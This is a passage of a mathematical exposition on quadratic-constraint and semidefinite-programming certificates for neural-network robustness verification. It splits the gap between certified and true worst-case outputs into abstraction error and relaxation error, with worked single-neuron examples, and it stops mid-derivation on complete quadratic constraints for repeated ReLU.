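# Abstraction error and relaxation error in quadratic-constraint certificates for neural networks

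## What is a quadratic-constraint certificate?

A quadratic-constraint certificate is a mathematical proof that some output of a neural network stays below a stated number for every input in a chosen set. Such proofs matter because an imperceptible change to an image can change the label a classifier assigns to it. Testing many altered images cannot rule out a harmful one, because there are infinitely many possible alterations, whereas a certificate covers the whole set. However, the certified number is usually higher than the largest value the output reaches, sometimes much higher, and the excess can enter at two different steps of the proof.

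Two groups developed the method in 2018 and 2019. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, approached it from optimization and used a technique called lifting. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, approached it from control theory and used the S-procedure. Derinkuyu and Pınar trace the S-procedure to Lure and Postnikov, who introduced it in 1944 without a theoretical justification. Yakubovich and his students supplied the theory in 1971.

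### The network and the question

A feedforward network turns an input vector $x$ into an output $f(x)$ by passing it through $\ell$ hidden layers:

$$x^0 = x, \qquad x^{k+1} = \phi(W^k x^k + b^k)\ \text{ for } k = 0,\dots,\ell-1, \qquad f(x) = W^\ell x^\ell + b^\ell.$$

Training determines the weight matrices $W^k$ and bias vectors $b^k$. The map $\phi$ applies the same scalar function, called the activation function, to each coordinate. Each coordinate of a hidden layer is called a neuron. The most common activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,z)$; another is the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh z$.

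The set of allowed inputs is usually a box, $l_i \le x_i \le u_i$ for each coordinate $i$. For an image this means that every pixel may move by at most some $\epsilon$ from its original value. The verification question is then a maximization over the box:

$$v^* = \max_{l \le x \le u} c^\top f(x).$$

The vector $c$ selects the quantity of interest. For a classifier, $c$ can have a $1$ in the entry for a wrong class and a $-1$ in the entry for the right one, so that $c^\top f(x)$ is the wrong class's score minus the right class's score. If $v^*$ is negative for every wrong class, no input in the box changes the label.

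Computing the true worst case $v^*$ is hard because the activation functions make the problem nonconvex. Exact methods exist, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. When Fazlyab and colleagues timed an exact mixed-integer solver on small random networks, it took an average of 0.04 seconds with one hidden layer and 26 seconds with two; they report no figure for three or more. The alternative is to compute an upper bound on $v^*$. A negative upper bound on the margin proves the network safe, but a positive one is inconclusive because the network may be unsafe or the bound may be loose.

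### Quadratic constraints and multipliers

Fazlyab and colleagues first replace each activation function with some constraints that its input $z$ and output $y$ satisfy. If $y = \tanh z$, then $y(z-y) \ge 0$, because the curve lies between the lines $y=0$ and $y=z$. If $y = \max(0,z)$, then $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and $y(y-z)=0$, and in this case no other pair $(z, y)$ satisfies all three. The box can be written in the same form, since $(x_i - l_i)(u_i - x_i) \ge 0$ exactly when $x_i$ lies between its limits $l_i$ and $u_i$.

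These are all quadratic constraints: inequalities or equalities of degree at most two that hold for every input-output pair of an activation function, or for every point of the input set. Stacking the inputs of a whole layer into $z$ and its outputs into $y$ gives the general form

$$\begin{bmatrix} z \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}^\top Q \begin{bmatrix} z \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } y = \phi(z),$$

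where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix. The final $1$ in the vector makes room for linear and constant terms, such as those in $y \ge z$. For a single tanh neuron,

$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

gives $2y(z-y) \ge 0$, the constraint above doubled.

One activation function has many valid matrices $Q$, because valid constraints remain valid when added together with weights. The weight on an inequality must be nonnegative, while the weight on an equality can have either sign. These weights are the multipliers. For one ReLU neuron, a companion paper by the same authors, *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019), uses a free multiplier $\lambda$ and two nonnegative ones, $\nu$ and $\eta$, which give

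$$2\lambda\, y(z-y) + 2\nu\,(y-z) + 2\eta\, y \ \ge\ 0.$$

Every choice of the three numbers gives a different true inequality about the same neuron. In the same way, nonnegative multipliers $\gamma_i$ on the box constraints produce a matrix $P$ for the input set, with

$$\begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}^\top P \begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \sum_i 2\gamma_i (x_i - l_i)(u_i - x_i) \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the box.}$$

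The last ingredient is the statement to prove, $c^\top f(x) \le d$ for some number $d$. It also has a matrix, $S$, whose quadratic form is $2(c^\top f(x) - d)$.

Take a network with one hidden layer, and write everything in terms of the input $x$ and the hidden values $x^1$. The input of the activation is $z = W^0x + b^0$ and the output of the network is $f(x) = W^1x^1 + b^1$, so substitution turns each of the three quadratic forms into a form in the single vector $(x, x^1, 1)$. For the activation constraints the substitution gives

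$$M_{\rm mid}(Q) = \begin{bmatrix} W^0 & 0 & b^0 \\ 0 & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}^\top Q \begin{bmatrix} W^0 & 0 & b^0 \\ 0 & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

and $M_{\rm in}(P)$ and $M_{\rm out}(S)$ arise in the same manner. The certificate is a choice of multipliers for which

$$M_{\rm in}(P) + M_{\rm mid}(Q) + M_{\rm out}(S) \preceq 0.$$

The symbol $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix is negative semidefinite: its quadratic form is zero or negative at every vector.

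### Why the inequality is a proof

Suppose some multipliers satisfy the matrix inequality. Take any $x$ in the box, let $x^1 = \phi(W^0x+b^0)$ be the hidden values that the network computes from it, and evaluate the quadratic form at $(x, x^1, 1)$. The result is a sum of three terms and is at most zero. The input term is nonnegative because $x$ lies in the box, and the activation term is nonnegative because $x^1$ is the output of the activation function. The output term, $2(c^\top f(x)-d)$, therefore cannot be positive, so $c^\top f(x) \le d$. Since $x$ was arbitrary, the bound holds on the whole box.

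This is the S-procedure: proving an inequality by writing it as a weighted sum of known quadratic constraints plus a quadratic that is never negative. A network with one input, one ReLU neuron and the box $-1 \le x \le 1$ is small enough to check by hand. Its output is $y = \max(0,x)$, whose largest value is plainly 1. The certificate for $d=1$ is the identity

$$1 - y \;=\; \tfrac12 (1-x)(1+x) \;+\; y(x-y) \;+\; \tfrac12 (x-y)^2 \;+\; \tfrac12 (1-y)^2,$$

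which holds for all numbers $x$ and $y$, as expanding the right-hand side confirms. On the right, the first product is nonnegative on the box, the second is zero for a ReLU, and the squares are never negative. So $y \le 1$. The multipliers are $\tfrac12$ on the box constraint and $1$ on the ReLU equality, and the other two ReLU constraints get weight zero. In matrix form, after doubling, the three terms add up to

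$$-\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues $0$, $-1$ and $-3$ and is therefore negative semidefinite.

The matrix inequality is linear in the multipliers and $d$ together, so we can find the smallest provable $d$, along with its multipliers, by solving a semidefinite program. This is a convex optimization problem in which a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns must be semidefinite. Fazlyab and colleagues call their program DeepSDP, and its optimal value is the certified bound, $v_S$. For deeper networks, we put all the layers into one vector $(x^0, x^1, \dots, x^\ell, 1)$. Every activation input is a linear function of that vector, so the same three terms and the same proof still work.

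The S-procedure can prove every true quadratic inequality when there is a single quadratic constraint that some point satisfies strictly. This result is called the S-lemma, and *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007) covers it in detail. With several constraints, the S-procedure can fail to prove inequalities that are true. It was exact for the one-neuron network above, but no general theorem guaranteed this because the network has four constraints.

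### Lifting

Raghunathan and colleagues start from the maximization itself. They too replace each ReLU with its three constraints and the box with its quadratic form, which turns verification into maximizing a linear objective under quadratic constraints. This problem is still nonconvex because the constraints contain products of variables.

Lifting removes the products by giving each one a name of its own. For one hidden layer, with $z$ now standing for the hidden values and the biases left out, collect the variables in $v = (1, x, z)$ and form the matrix $G = vv^\top$. Its entries are all the variables and all their pairwise products. Write $G[xz^\top]$ for the block that holds the products of inputs with hidden values, and so on. Every constraint is now linear in $G$:

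$$\begin{aligned} \max_G\ \ & c^\top G[z] \\ \text{subject to}\ \ & G[z] \ge 0, \quad G[z] \ge W G[x], \quad \mathrm{diag}(G[zz^\top]) = \mathrm{diag}(W G[xz^\top]), \\ & \mathrm{diag}(G[xx^\top]) \le (l+u)\odot G[x] - l \odot u, \quad G[1] = 1. \end{aligned}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The problem is now nonconvex only because $G$ must have the form $vv^\top$, or equivalently be positive semidefinite with rank one. Raghunathan and colleagues drop the rank condition and keep $G \succeq 0$, which makes the problem convex. Every network computation still gives an allowed $G$, so the maximum is again an upper bound on $v^*$.

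A drawback of this method is the size of $G$. One of the networks tested on images of handwritten digits has 784 inputs and 350 hidden neurons, so $G$ has 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries. Certification took about 25 minutes per example on average on a four-core processor. The number of entries grows quadratically with the size of the network, and *(DNN)^2* (2026) still identifies the resulting memory use as the limit on where the method can be applied.

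### Two forms of one program

Lifting and the S-procedure give the primal and dual forms of Shor's relaxation, a standard way of making quadratic problems convex. *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (2023) presents both forms. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, derive DeepSDP as the dual of the lifted program.

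The one-neuron example shows the connection. Take its identity and replace each product by the matching entry of a lifted matrix $G$:

$$1 - G[y] = \tfrac12\bigl(1 - G[x^2]\bigr) + \bigl(G[xy] - G[y^2]\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(G[x^2] - 2G[xy] + G[y^2]\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - 2G[y] + G[y^2]\bigr).$$

The lifted box constraint makes the first bracket nonnegative, and the lifted ReLU equality makes the second zero. The last two brackets are quadratic forms of $G$, which are nonnegative because $G \succeq 0$. Hence $G[y] \le 1$ for every allowed matrix, whatever its rank. The same argument shows that, for any network, each bound the S-procedure proves is also an upper bound on the lifted maximum.

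The two values coincide only if a regularity condition holds. Azuma and colleagues assume that both programs have optimal solutions and that the optimal multipliers form a bounded set. A more familiar condition is strict feasibility, which on the lifted side requires an allowed $G$ with no zero eigenvalue. Networks can easily violate it. If a neuron is off for every input in the box and the program includes its upper bound of zero, the corresponding diagonal entry of $G$ must be zero, so $G$ has a zero eigenvalue. The two values can still agree without strict feasibility. For polynomial problems over a bounded set, Josz and Henrion (2014), in *Strong duality in Lasserre's hierarchy for polynomial optimization*, proved that they agree if the constraints include a redundant one that confines all the variables to a ball.

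Solvers can fail to compute $v_S$ for deeper networks. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, ran the lifted program of 2018 on networks with 20 neurons per layer and counted a problem as solved when the primal and dual values agreed to within $10^{-6}$. The solver succeeded on 98 percent of the problems at 8 layers, 14 percent at 10 and none at 12. When a run fails in this way, the number it returns is not $v_S$, and the gap between that number and the true value may reflect numerical error more than the method.

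The multiplier and lifted programs must also use the same constraints for their values to be equal. In experiments by Fazlyab and colleagues, DeepSDP gave tighter bounds than the 2018 program, especially for deep networks. They attribute this to additional constraints that couple pairs of neurons. Duality supports their explanation, because when the regularity condition holds, the choice between multipliers and lifting cannot by itself produce such a difference.

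### Where accuracy can go

A certificate can lose accuracy in two steps. The first is replacing the network with a list of constraints. For example, the hyperbolic tangent equals about 0.76 at $z=1$, but the constraint $y(z-y)\ge 0$ admits every $y$ from 0 to 1. The soundness proof uses only the fact that the network's values satisfy the constraints, so the certified bound also holds for these extra points and cannot be lower than the largest output among them. The loss from this step is the abstraction error. The second step is combining the constraints. A weighted sum of the constraints can prove less than they jointly imply, just as the lifted program admits matrices that no single point could produce. The loss from this step is the relaxation error. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) makes nearly the same distinction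 when it attributes a formulation's accuracy both to how faithfully it represents the network's computation and to how it relaxes the constraints that remain intractable.

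## What exactly are abstraction error and relaxation error?

The gap between a certified bound and the true worst case is a single number, so it does not show how large each error is. Separating the two errors also requires knowing the largest output among all points that satisfy the constraints, including points the network cannot produce.

### The three values

Collect all the values in a network, from the input to the last hidden layer, in one vector $w$, and write the objective $c^\top f(x)$ as a linear function $g(w)$. A description is a list of quadratic constraints on $w$, made up of inequalities $q_i(w) \ge 0$ and equalities $r_j(w) = 0$, that stands for the input box and the activation functions. It is exact if only true network values satisfy it. Three optimization problems share the objective $g$:

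$$\begin{aligned} v^* &= \max\ \{\, g(w) : \text{the network produces } w \text{ from some input in the box} \,\}, \\ v_Q &= \max\ \{\, g(w) : q_i(w) \ge 0 \text{ and } r_j(w) = 0 \text{ for all } i, j \,\}, \\ v_S &= \min\ \{\, d : d - g = \textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i q_i + \sum_j \mu_j r_j + s, \ \ \lambda_i \ge 0, \ \ s \text{ a quadratic that is never negative} \,\}. \end{aligned}$$

The described worst case, $v_Q$, is a new quantity alongside the familiar true worst case $v^*$ and certified bound $v_S$. It is the exact worst case of what Fazlyab and colleagues call a "constrained" network, which drops the activation functions and keeps only the constraints they impose. Finding $v_Q$ means solving a nonconvex problem to global optimality, which usually takes a lot of computation, although there are ways to compute it or bound it from both sides.

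The three values always come in the same order. Every vector the network can produce satisfies the description, so $v_Q$ is a maximum over a larger set than $v^*$, and $v^* \le v_Q$. A certified $d$ bounds $g$ at every point that satisfies the description, so $v_Q \le v_S$. This second inequality is weak duality, which *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming* (2026) states for every quadratic program, with no conditions attached. The total gap therefore splits into two parts:

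$$v_S - v^* \;=\; \underbrace{(v_Q - v^*)}_{\text{abstraction error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(v_S - v_Q)}_{\text{relaxation error}}.$$

Neither error can be negative, so a total gap of zero means that both are zero. If no multipliers work for any $d$, then $v_S$ is infinite.

The names of the two errors are not standard, but the lifting derivation already separates the two steps. In the version by Ueda and colleagues, $v_Q$ is the value of the quadratic program just before they drop the rank condition.

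### One neuron in full

Take a single ReLU neuron, $y = \max(0, x)$, with $x$ between $-1$ and $3$, and maximize $x/4 - y$. Describe it with only two constraints:

$$y(x-y) \ge 0, \qquad (x+1)(3-x) \ge 0.$$

For negative $x$, the neuron outputs zero and the objective is $x/4$, which is negative. For positive $x$, the objective is $x/4 - x = -3x/4$, which is also negative. The maximum is therefore at $x = 0$, so the true worst case is $v^* = 0$.

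The described worst case is $v_Q = 3/4$. The constraint $y(x-y) \ge 0$ holds exactly when $y$ lies between $0$ and $x$, so the described set is a pair of triangles that touch at the origin. One has corners $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(3,3)$, and the other has corners $(0,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$. A linear objective reaches its maximum over a triangle at a corner, and here the largest value, $3/4$, occurs at both $(3,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The neuron can produce neither point, because it outputs $3$ at $x=3$ and $0$ at $x=-1$.

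The certified bound is higher still. The identity

$$\tfrac78 - \left(\tfrac{x}{4} - y\right) \;=\; \tfrac12\, y(x-y) \;+\; \tfrac18\, (x+1)(3-x) \;+\; \tfrac12 \left(y - \tfrac{x}{2} + 1\right)^2$$

certifies the bound $7/8$. To check it, expand the three terms on the right:

$$\left(\tfrac12 xy - \tfrac12 y^2\right) + \left(\tfrac38 + \tfrac14 x - \tfrac18 x^2\right) + \left(\tfrac12 y^2 + \tfrac18 x^2 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 xy + y - \tfrac12 x\right).$$

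All the products cancel, and $\tfrac78 - \tfrac14 x + y$ is left.

No other multipliers do better. A certificate is an identity between polynomials, so it holds at every point of the plane, including points outside the described set. Evaluate any certificate at $(2, 0)$ and at $(-2,-2)$, and average the results with weights $5/8$ and $3/8$. The expression $y(x-y)$ is zero at both points. The expression $(x+1)(3-x)$ equals $3$ at one and $-5$ at the other, so its weighted average is $\tfrac{15}{8} - \tfrac{15}{8} = 0$. The leftover quadratic is never negative. The average of $d - (x/4 - y)$ is then at least zero, which means that $d$ is at least the average of the objective:

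$$\tfrac58 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac38 \cdot \tfrac32 = \tfrac78.$$

So $v_S = 7/8$. The total gap of $7/8$ consists of an abstraction error of $3/4$ and a relaxation error of $1/8$.

The averaging argument also shows what goes wrong in the second step. The point $(-2,-2)$ lies outside the box, so no single described point can equal it. But a weighted sum of constraints cannot tell a point that satisfies the box constraint from a mixture that satisfies it only on average. In the lifted program, this mixture is the matrix

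$$G = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 & -\tfrac34 \\ \tfrac12 & 4 & \tfrac32 \\ -\tfrac34 & \tfrac32 & \tfrac32 \end{bmatrix} = \tfrac58 \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}^\top + \tfrac38 \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \\ -2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \\ -2 \end{bmatrix}^\top,$$

which satisfies every lifted constraint and has rank two. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* explains gaps in the same way: a constraint can hold for the sum of a matrix's factors and fail for the factors individually.

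Now add the two constraints that the description left out, $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$. Together they make $y(x-y)$ at most zero, while the description already requires it to be at least zero. It must therefore equal zero, and the description becomes exact. That brings $v_Q$ down to $v^* = 0$. The certified bound also falls to zero, because

$$0 - \left(\tfrac{x}{4} - y\right) = \tfrac34\, y + \tfrac14\, (y - x),$$

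which uses only the new constraints. Here one change removed both errors. That is partly luck, since a different objective on this same neuron leaves a relaxation error even when the description is exact.

### What each error depends on

A loose description may cost nothing. Keep the two-constraint description of the neuron and maximize $y$ instead of $x/4 - y$. The true maximum is 3, at $x = 3$. The described set still contains two triangles full of points that the neuron cannot produce, but none of them has $y$ above 3, so $v_Q = 3$ as well. The S-procedure finds this bound without loss:

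$$3 - y = \tfrac13\, y(x-y) + \tfrac14\, (x+1)(3-x) + \tfrac14\left(x - \tfrac23 y - 1\right)^2 + \tfrac29\, (y-3)^2.$$

Abstraction error depends on both the description and the objective. A plot of how closely some constraints fit an activation function is only indirect evidence of this error, because the extra area the constraints allow adds error only if the objective is larger there than anywhere on the real network.

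For a fixed objective, abstraction error depends only on the described set, so two lists of constraints with the same solutions have the same $v_Q$. Relaxation error depends on how the list is written. For the earlier objective $x/4 - y$, suppose we write the box as two linear constraints, $x + 1 \ge 0$ and $3 - x \ge 0$, instead of their product. The described set stays the same, but now no certificate exists for any $d$. If $y(x-y)$ gets a positive multiplier, the leftover quadratic contains a term in $xy$ and no term in $x^2$, so it is negative somewhere. If that multiplier is zero, nothing can cancel the $y$ in the objective.

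Moving in the other direction, every described point has $x \le 3$ and $y \ge -1$, so $(y+1)(3-x) \ge 0$ is a redundant constraint: it follows from the others and removes no points. Adding it to the original pair gives

$$\tfrac34 - \left(\tfrac{x}{4} - y\right) = \tfrac13\, y(x-y) + \tfrac1{48}\, (x+1)(3-x) + \tfrac16\, (y+1)(3-x) + \tfrac13\left(y - \tfrac{x}{4} + \tfrac34\right)^2,$$

and the relaxation error is gone. The abstraction error is still $3/4$.

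| Constraints for the same described set | $v_Q$ | $v_S$ | Relaxation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y(x-y) \ge 0$, $\ x+1 \ge 0$, $\ 3-x \ge 0$ | $3/4$ | infinite | infinite |
| $y(x-y) \ge 0$, $\ (x+1)(3-x) \ge 0$ | $3/4$ | $7/8$ | $1/8$ |
| The same two, and $(y+1)(3-x) \ge 0$ | $3/4$ | $3/4$ | $0$ |

This behavior also occurs outside neural networks. Pólik and Terlaky give an example with four constraints, $u^2 \ge 1$, $v^2 \ge 1$, $u \ge 0$ and $v \ge 0$. Together they imply $uv \ge 1$, but no weighted sum of them proves it. Dümbgen, Holmes and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Globally Optimal State Estimation Using Automatically Tightened Semidefinite Relaxations*, encountered the problem in robotics, where practitioners often spend a long time searching by hand for redundant constraints that make a semidefinite program exact. They point out that reformulating a problem can change both the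 number and the form of the redundant constraints it needs, and they automate the search. *Invariants of SDP exactness in quadratic programming* (2022) gives conditions under which the set of objectives that a relaxation solves exactly does not depend on the equations chosen to define the feasible set. Without such conditions, the relaxation error depends on the particular list of constraints used.

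### Linear-programming verifiers

Many of the fastest verifiers replace each activation function with linear inequalities. Suppose interval arithmetic or a similar method has shown that the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. The tightest linear description of that neuron is then a triangle:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

When the constraints are linear, weighted sums of them can prove everything they jointly imply. This is the Farkas lemma, and the Farkas theorem extends it to convex constraints that some point satisfies strictly. The optimum of the linear program is therefore the described worst case, and $v_S = v_Q$. There is no relaxation error in the sense defined above, and the whole gap is abstraction error. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves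 the corresponding duality result for a broad family of these verifiers, including ones with curved convex bounds. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) relies on the same fact when it derives its bounds from the dual of a linear program, and it cites strong duality.

For a single neuron, the triangle adds no error, because it is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph and a linear objective has the same maximum over a set and over its hull. The triangles can add error when neurons share inputs. For example, if a network has two identical neurons, $y_1 = y_2 = \max(0,x)$ with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and outputs $y_1 - y_2$, its output is always zero. But at $x = 0$ each triangle allows any value from 0 to $1/2$, so $y_1 = 1/2$ and $y_2 = 0$ is feasible for the linear program. The program's optimum is $1/2$, which is entirely abstraction error, so a better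 solver cannot reduce it.

Salman and colleagues found this limit in large experiments. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the triangle program to optimality for ReLU networks trained on two image datasets, and compared the results with those of a fast verifier that uses good but not optimal multipliers. The optimal solutions were only slightly better. They gave lower bounds on the smallest perturbation that changes a label, and a gradient-based attack found perturbations consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than those bounds. Some of that gap may come from the attack, which need not find the smallest such perturbation. However, Salman and colleagues also compared against exact mixed-integer answers and again found that solving the triangle program to optimality did not close much of the gap.

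Progress on these verifiers therefore has to come from a better description. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) substantially strengthens verification by adding tighter inequalities for individual neurons. Other verifiers keep only two lines per neuron, one above the activation function and one below, and tune their slopes. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, note that under mild conditions the fast procedure for propagating these lines through a network gives the same bound as a linear-programming solver. Tuning the slopes thus means choosing a better description and solving it exactly each time. Their method of constructing the lines verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods.

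Salman and colleagues also considered a method that keeps each equation $y = \phi(z)$ unchanged instead of replacing the activation functions. It attaches a multiplier to each equation and takes the Lagrangian dual. For ReLU and many other activation functions, they proved that this gives the same bound as the tightest layer-by-layer convex description. Here the description is exact, so all of the loss comes from the multipliers. The same loss is therefore abstraction error under the convex description and relaxation error under the exact one. A claim about the size of either error means little without a stated description. For a linear-programming verifier, the natural choice is the list of linear inequalities that the solver receives.

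### What the literature calls these errors

Papers on verification use several words for these losses, and most of the words cover both.

"Relaxation gap" usually means the total gap. *A Unified View* defines it as the difference between the optimal values of the exact and relaxed problems. *(DNN)^2* uses the term for both linear and semidefinite programs, even though linear programs have no relaxation error. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses it more narrowly for the distance between one neuron's activation function and its linear bounds, which contributes locally to abstraction error.

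"Conservative" also has more than one meaning. *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (2020) calls quadratic-constraint bounds conservative because they must hold for everything that satisfies the constraints, which fairly describes abstraction error. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, apply the word to generic constraints that fit an activation function loosely on a bounded interval. They also describe reducing conservatism for ReLU networks by exploiting dependencies between neurons. If the description already contains the exact ReLU constraints and the input box, any true dependency is redundant, so using it can reduce only relaxation error.

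Fazlyab and colleagues use "conservative" in both senses within one paper. They call certain bounds on an activation function's slope too conservative because the bounds leave out, for example, the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative. They also report that conservatism is reduced by constraints coupling pairs of neurons, which are redundant when the ReLU is described exactly. They usually call the first step "abstraction", hence the name abstraction error, but in their paper on probabilistic verification the heading for the same step is "relaxation of nonlinearities".

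### When a certificate fails

Often we only need to know whether the network's output never exceeds some threshold $\tau$. The network is safe if $v^* \le \tau$, and its safety margin is $\tau - v^*$. A certificate can prove this only if $v_S \le \tau$, which means the total gap is no larger than the margin. Because the total gap is the sum of the two errors, we cannot tell from a failed run which of them was responsible.

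The remedy for a failed certificate depends on which error caused the failure. Consider the neuron again with its two-constraint description, for which $v^* = 0$, $v_Q = 3/4$ and $v_S = 7/8$. With a threshold of $1$, the certificate succeeds despite both errors. With a threshold of $0.8$, it fails, but adding the redundant constraint $(y+1)(3-x) \ge 0$ makes it succeed. With a threshold of $0.5$, no redundant constraint can help, because the described set contains the point $(3,0)$, where the objective is $3/4$. Proving this bound, which is true, requires adding constraints that remove points from the set, such as $y \ge x$.

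## Which activation functions can quadratic constraints describe exactly?

If quadratic constraints describe a network exactly, $v_Q$ and $v^*$ are maxima over the same set, so abstraction error is zero for every objective. Such a description exists for ReLU networks but not for networks with tanh or sigmoid activations, which quadratic constraints can only approximate, though as closely as we like.

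### ReLU

The three ReLU constraints on a neuron with input $z$ and output $y$ are

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y(y-z) = 0.$$

If $y = \max(0,z)$, then $y$ is at least as large as both $0$ and $z$ and equals one of them, so all three constraints hold. Conversely, if all three constraints hold, the equality implies that $y = 0$ or $y = z$. If $y = 0$, then $y \ge z$ gives $z \le 0$, so $\max(0,z) = 0 = y$. If $y = z$, then $y \ge 0$ gives $z \ge 0$, so $\max(0,z) = z = y$.

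Khalife and colleagues weaken the equality to $y(z-y) \ge 0$. As in the earlier one-neuron example, the description stays exact, and the only change is that the multiplier must be nonnegative instead of free. In the basic program, with the input box and these three constraints per neuron, this doesn't affect the certified bound either. The objective is linear, the box constraints involve only inputs, and no neuron's input depends on its own output. In any certificate, $y_i^2$ therefore appears only in the term $\lambda_i\, y_i(z_i - y_i)$ and in the leftover quadratic $s$. Its coefficients must cancel, so $\lambda_i = s_{ii}$, which is nonnegative because $s$ is never negative. The multiplier is thus nonnegative even with the equality constraint. This argument fails if the program also contains quadratic bounds on hidden values, such as $(y_i - l)(u - y_i) \ge 0$.

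Imposing the three constraints on each neuron separately describes the whole network exactly. Suppose a vector $(x^0, x^1, \dots, x^\ell)$ satisfies them along with the box constraints. Then $x^0$ lies in the box and determines the first layer's inputs, $W^0x^0 + b^0$, so the constraints force $x^1$ to be that layer's true output. In the same way, $x^1$ determines $x^2$, and so on up to $x^\ell$. The network therefore computes every vector that satisfies the constraints, and $v_Q = v^*$. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) constructs exact descriptions of ReLU controllers in this way.

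Describing neurons separately preserves the dependence between them if each neuron's output is an exact function of its input, because the dependence comes from their shared inputs. The triangle description loses this dependence, since it allows two identical neurons to have different outputs for the same input. Any gap that remains for a ReLU network whose neurons are each described exactly is therefore entirely relaxation error.

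### Other piecewise linear functions

The same proof works for the larger of any two linear functions. For $y = \max(\alpha z, \beta z)$, Fazlyab and colleagues and Azuma and colleagues use

$$(y - \alpha z)(y - \beta z) = 0, \qquad y \ge \alpha z, \qquad y \ge \beta z.$$

The equality makes $y$ one of the two values, and the inequalities make it the larger one. With $\beta = 1$ and $0 < \alpha < 1$, this is the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. Quadratic constraints can also exactly describe the MaxMin activation, which sorts a pair of inputs, because $y_1 = \max(z_1, z_2)$ has the same kind of description and $y_2 = z_1 + z_2 - y_1$ is linear.

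Saturation limits a value to the interval from $-1$ to $1$. It can be built from two ReLUs and an auxiliary variable $u$:

$$u = -1 + \max(0, z+1), \qquad y = 1 - \max(0, 1-u).$$

Each ReLU gets its three constraints. The auxiliary variable $u$ adds no freedom, because $z$ determines it. Any continuous function with finitely many linear pieces is a sum of a linear function and some ReLUs, so this construction covers every such function.

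For saturation, however, three constraints on $z$ and $y$ alone are enough:

$$1 - y^2 \ge 0, \qquad (y-z)(1-y) \ge 0, \qquad (z-y)(1+y) \ge 0.$$

If $y$ is strictly between $-1$ and $1$, the last two constraints give $y \ge z$ and $z \ge y$, so $y = z$. If $y = 1$, the last constraint gives $z \ge 1$, and if $y = -1$, the middle constraint gives $z \le -1$. For comparison, the sampling method of Khalife and colleagues produced five constraints for saturation on the interval from $-5$ to $5$.

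### What the constant 1 contributes

The quadratic forms in these certificates act on the vector $(z, y, 1)$. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that the usual definition in robust control leaves out the final $1$. Without it, every term has degree exactly two, so the linear constraints $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge z$ are unavailable. For a single ReLU neuron, only $y(y-z) = 0$ is left, which allows both $y = 0$ and $y = z$ at every input.

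This can leave a significant abstraction error. For the earlier neuron with objective $x/4 - y$, the box and this equality still allow the points $(3,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$, so the error is still $3/4$.

Quadratic constraints with no linear or constant terms cannot describe ReLU exactly, no matter how many are combined. A quadratic form of this kind has the same value at $(z,y)$ and $(-z,-y)$. If $(z,y)$ lies on the graph of ReLU, then $(-z,-y)$ lies on the graph of $\min(0,z)$, the flipped ReLU. The flipped ReLU therefore satisfies every such constraint that ReLU satisfies.

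### The complete set for repeated ReLU

How much can such constraints achieve when they also link neurons? Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, answer this for a layer of $n$ ReLU neurons. They characterize every symmetric matrix $M$ for which

$$\begin{bmatrix} z \\ y \end{bmatrix}^\top M \begin{bmatrix} z \\ y \end{bmatrix} \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } y = \max(0,z),$$

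where $z$ and $y$ are now vectors and the maximum applies to each coordinate.

The idea is to fix which neurons are on. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with $+1$ for each neuron that is on and $-1$ for each neuron that is off, and let $t$ contain the absolute values of the inputs. Then $z = Dt$ and $y = \tfrac12(I+D)t$, and the quadratic form becomes $t^\top M_D\, t$ with

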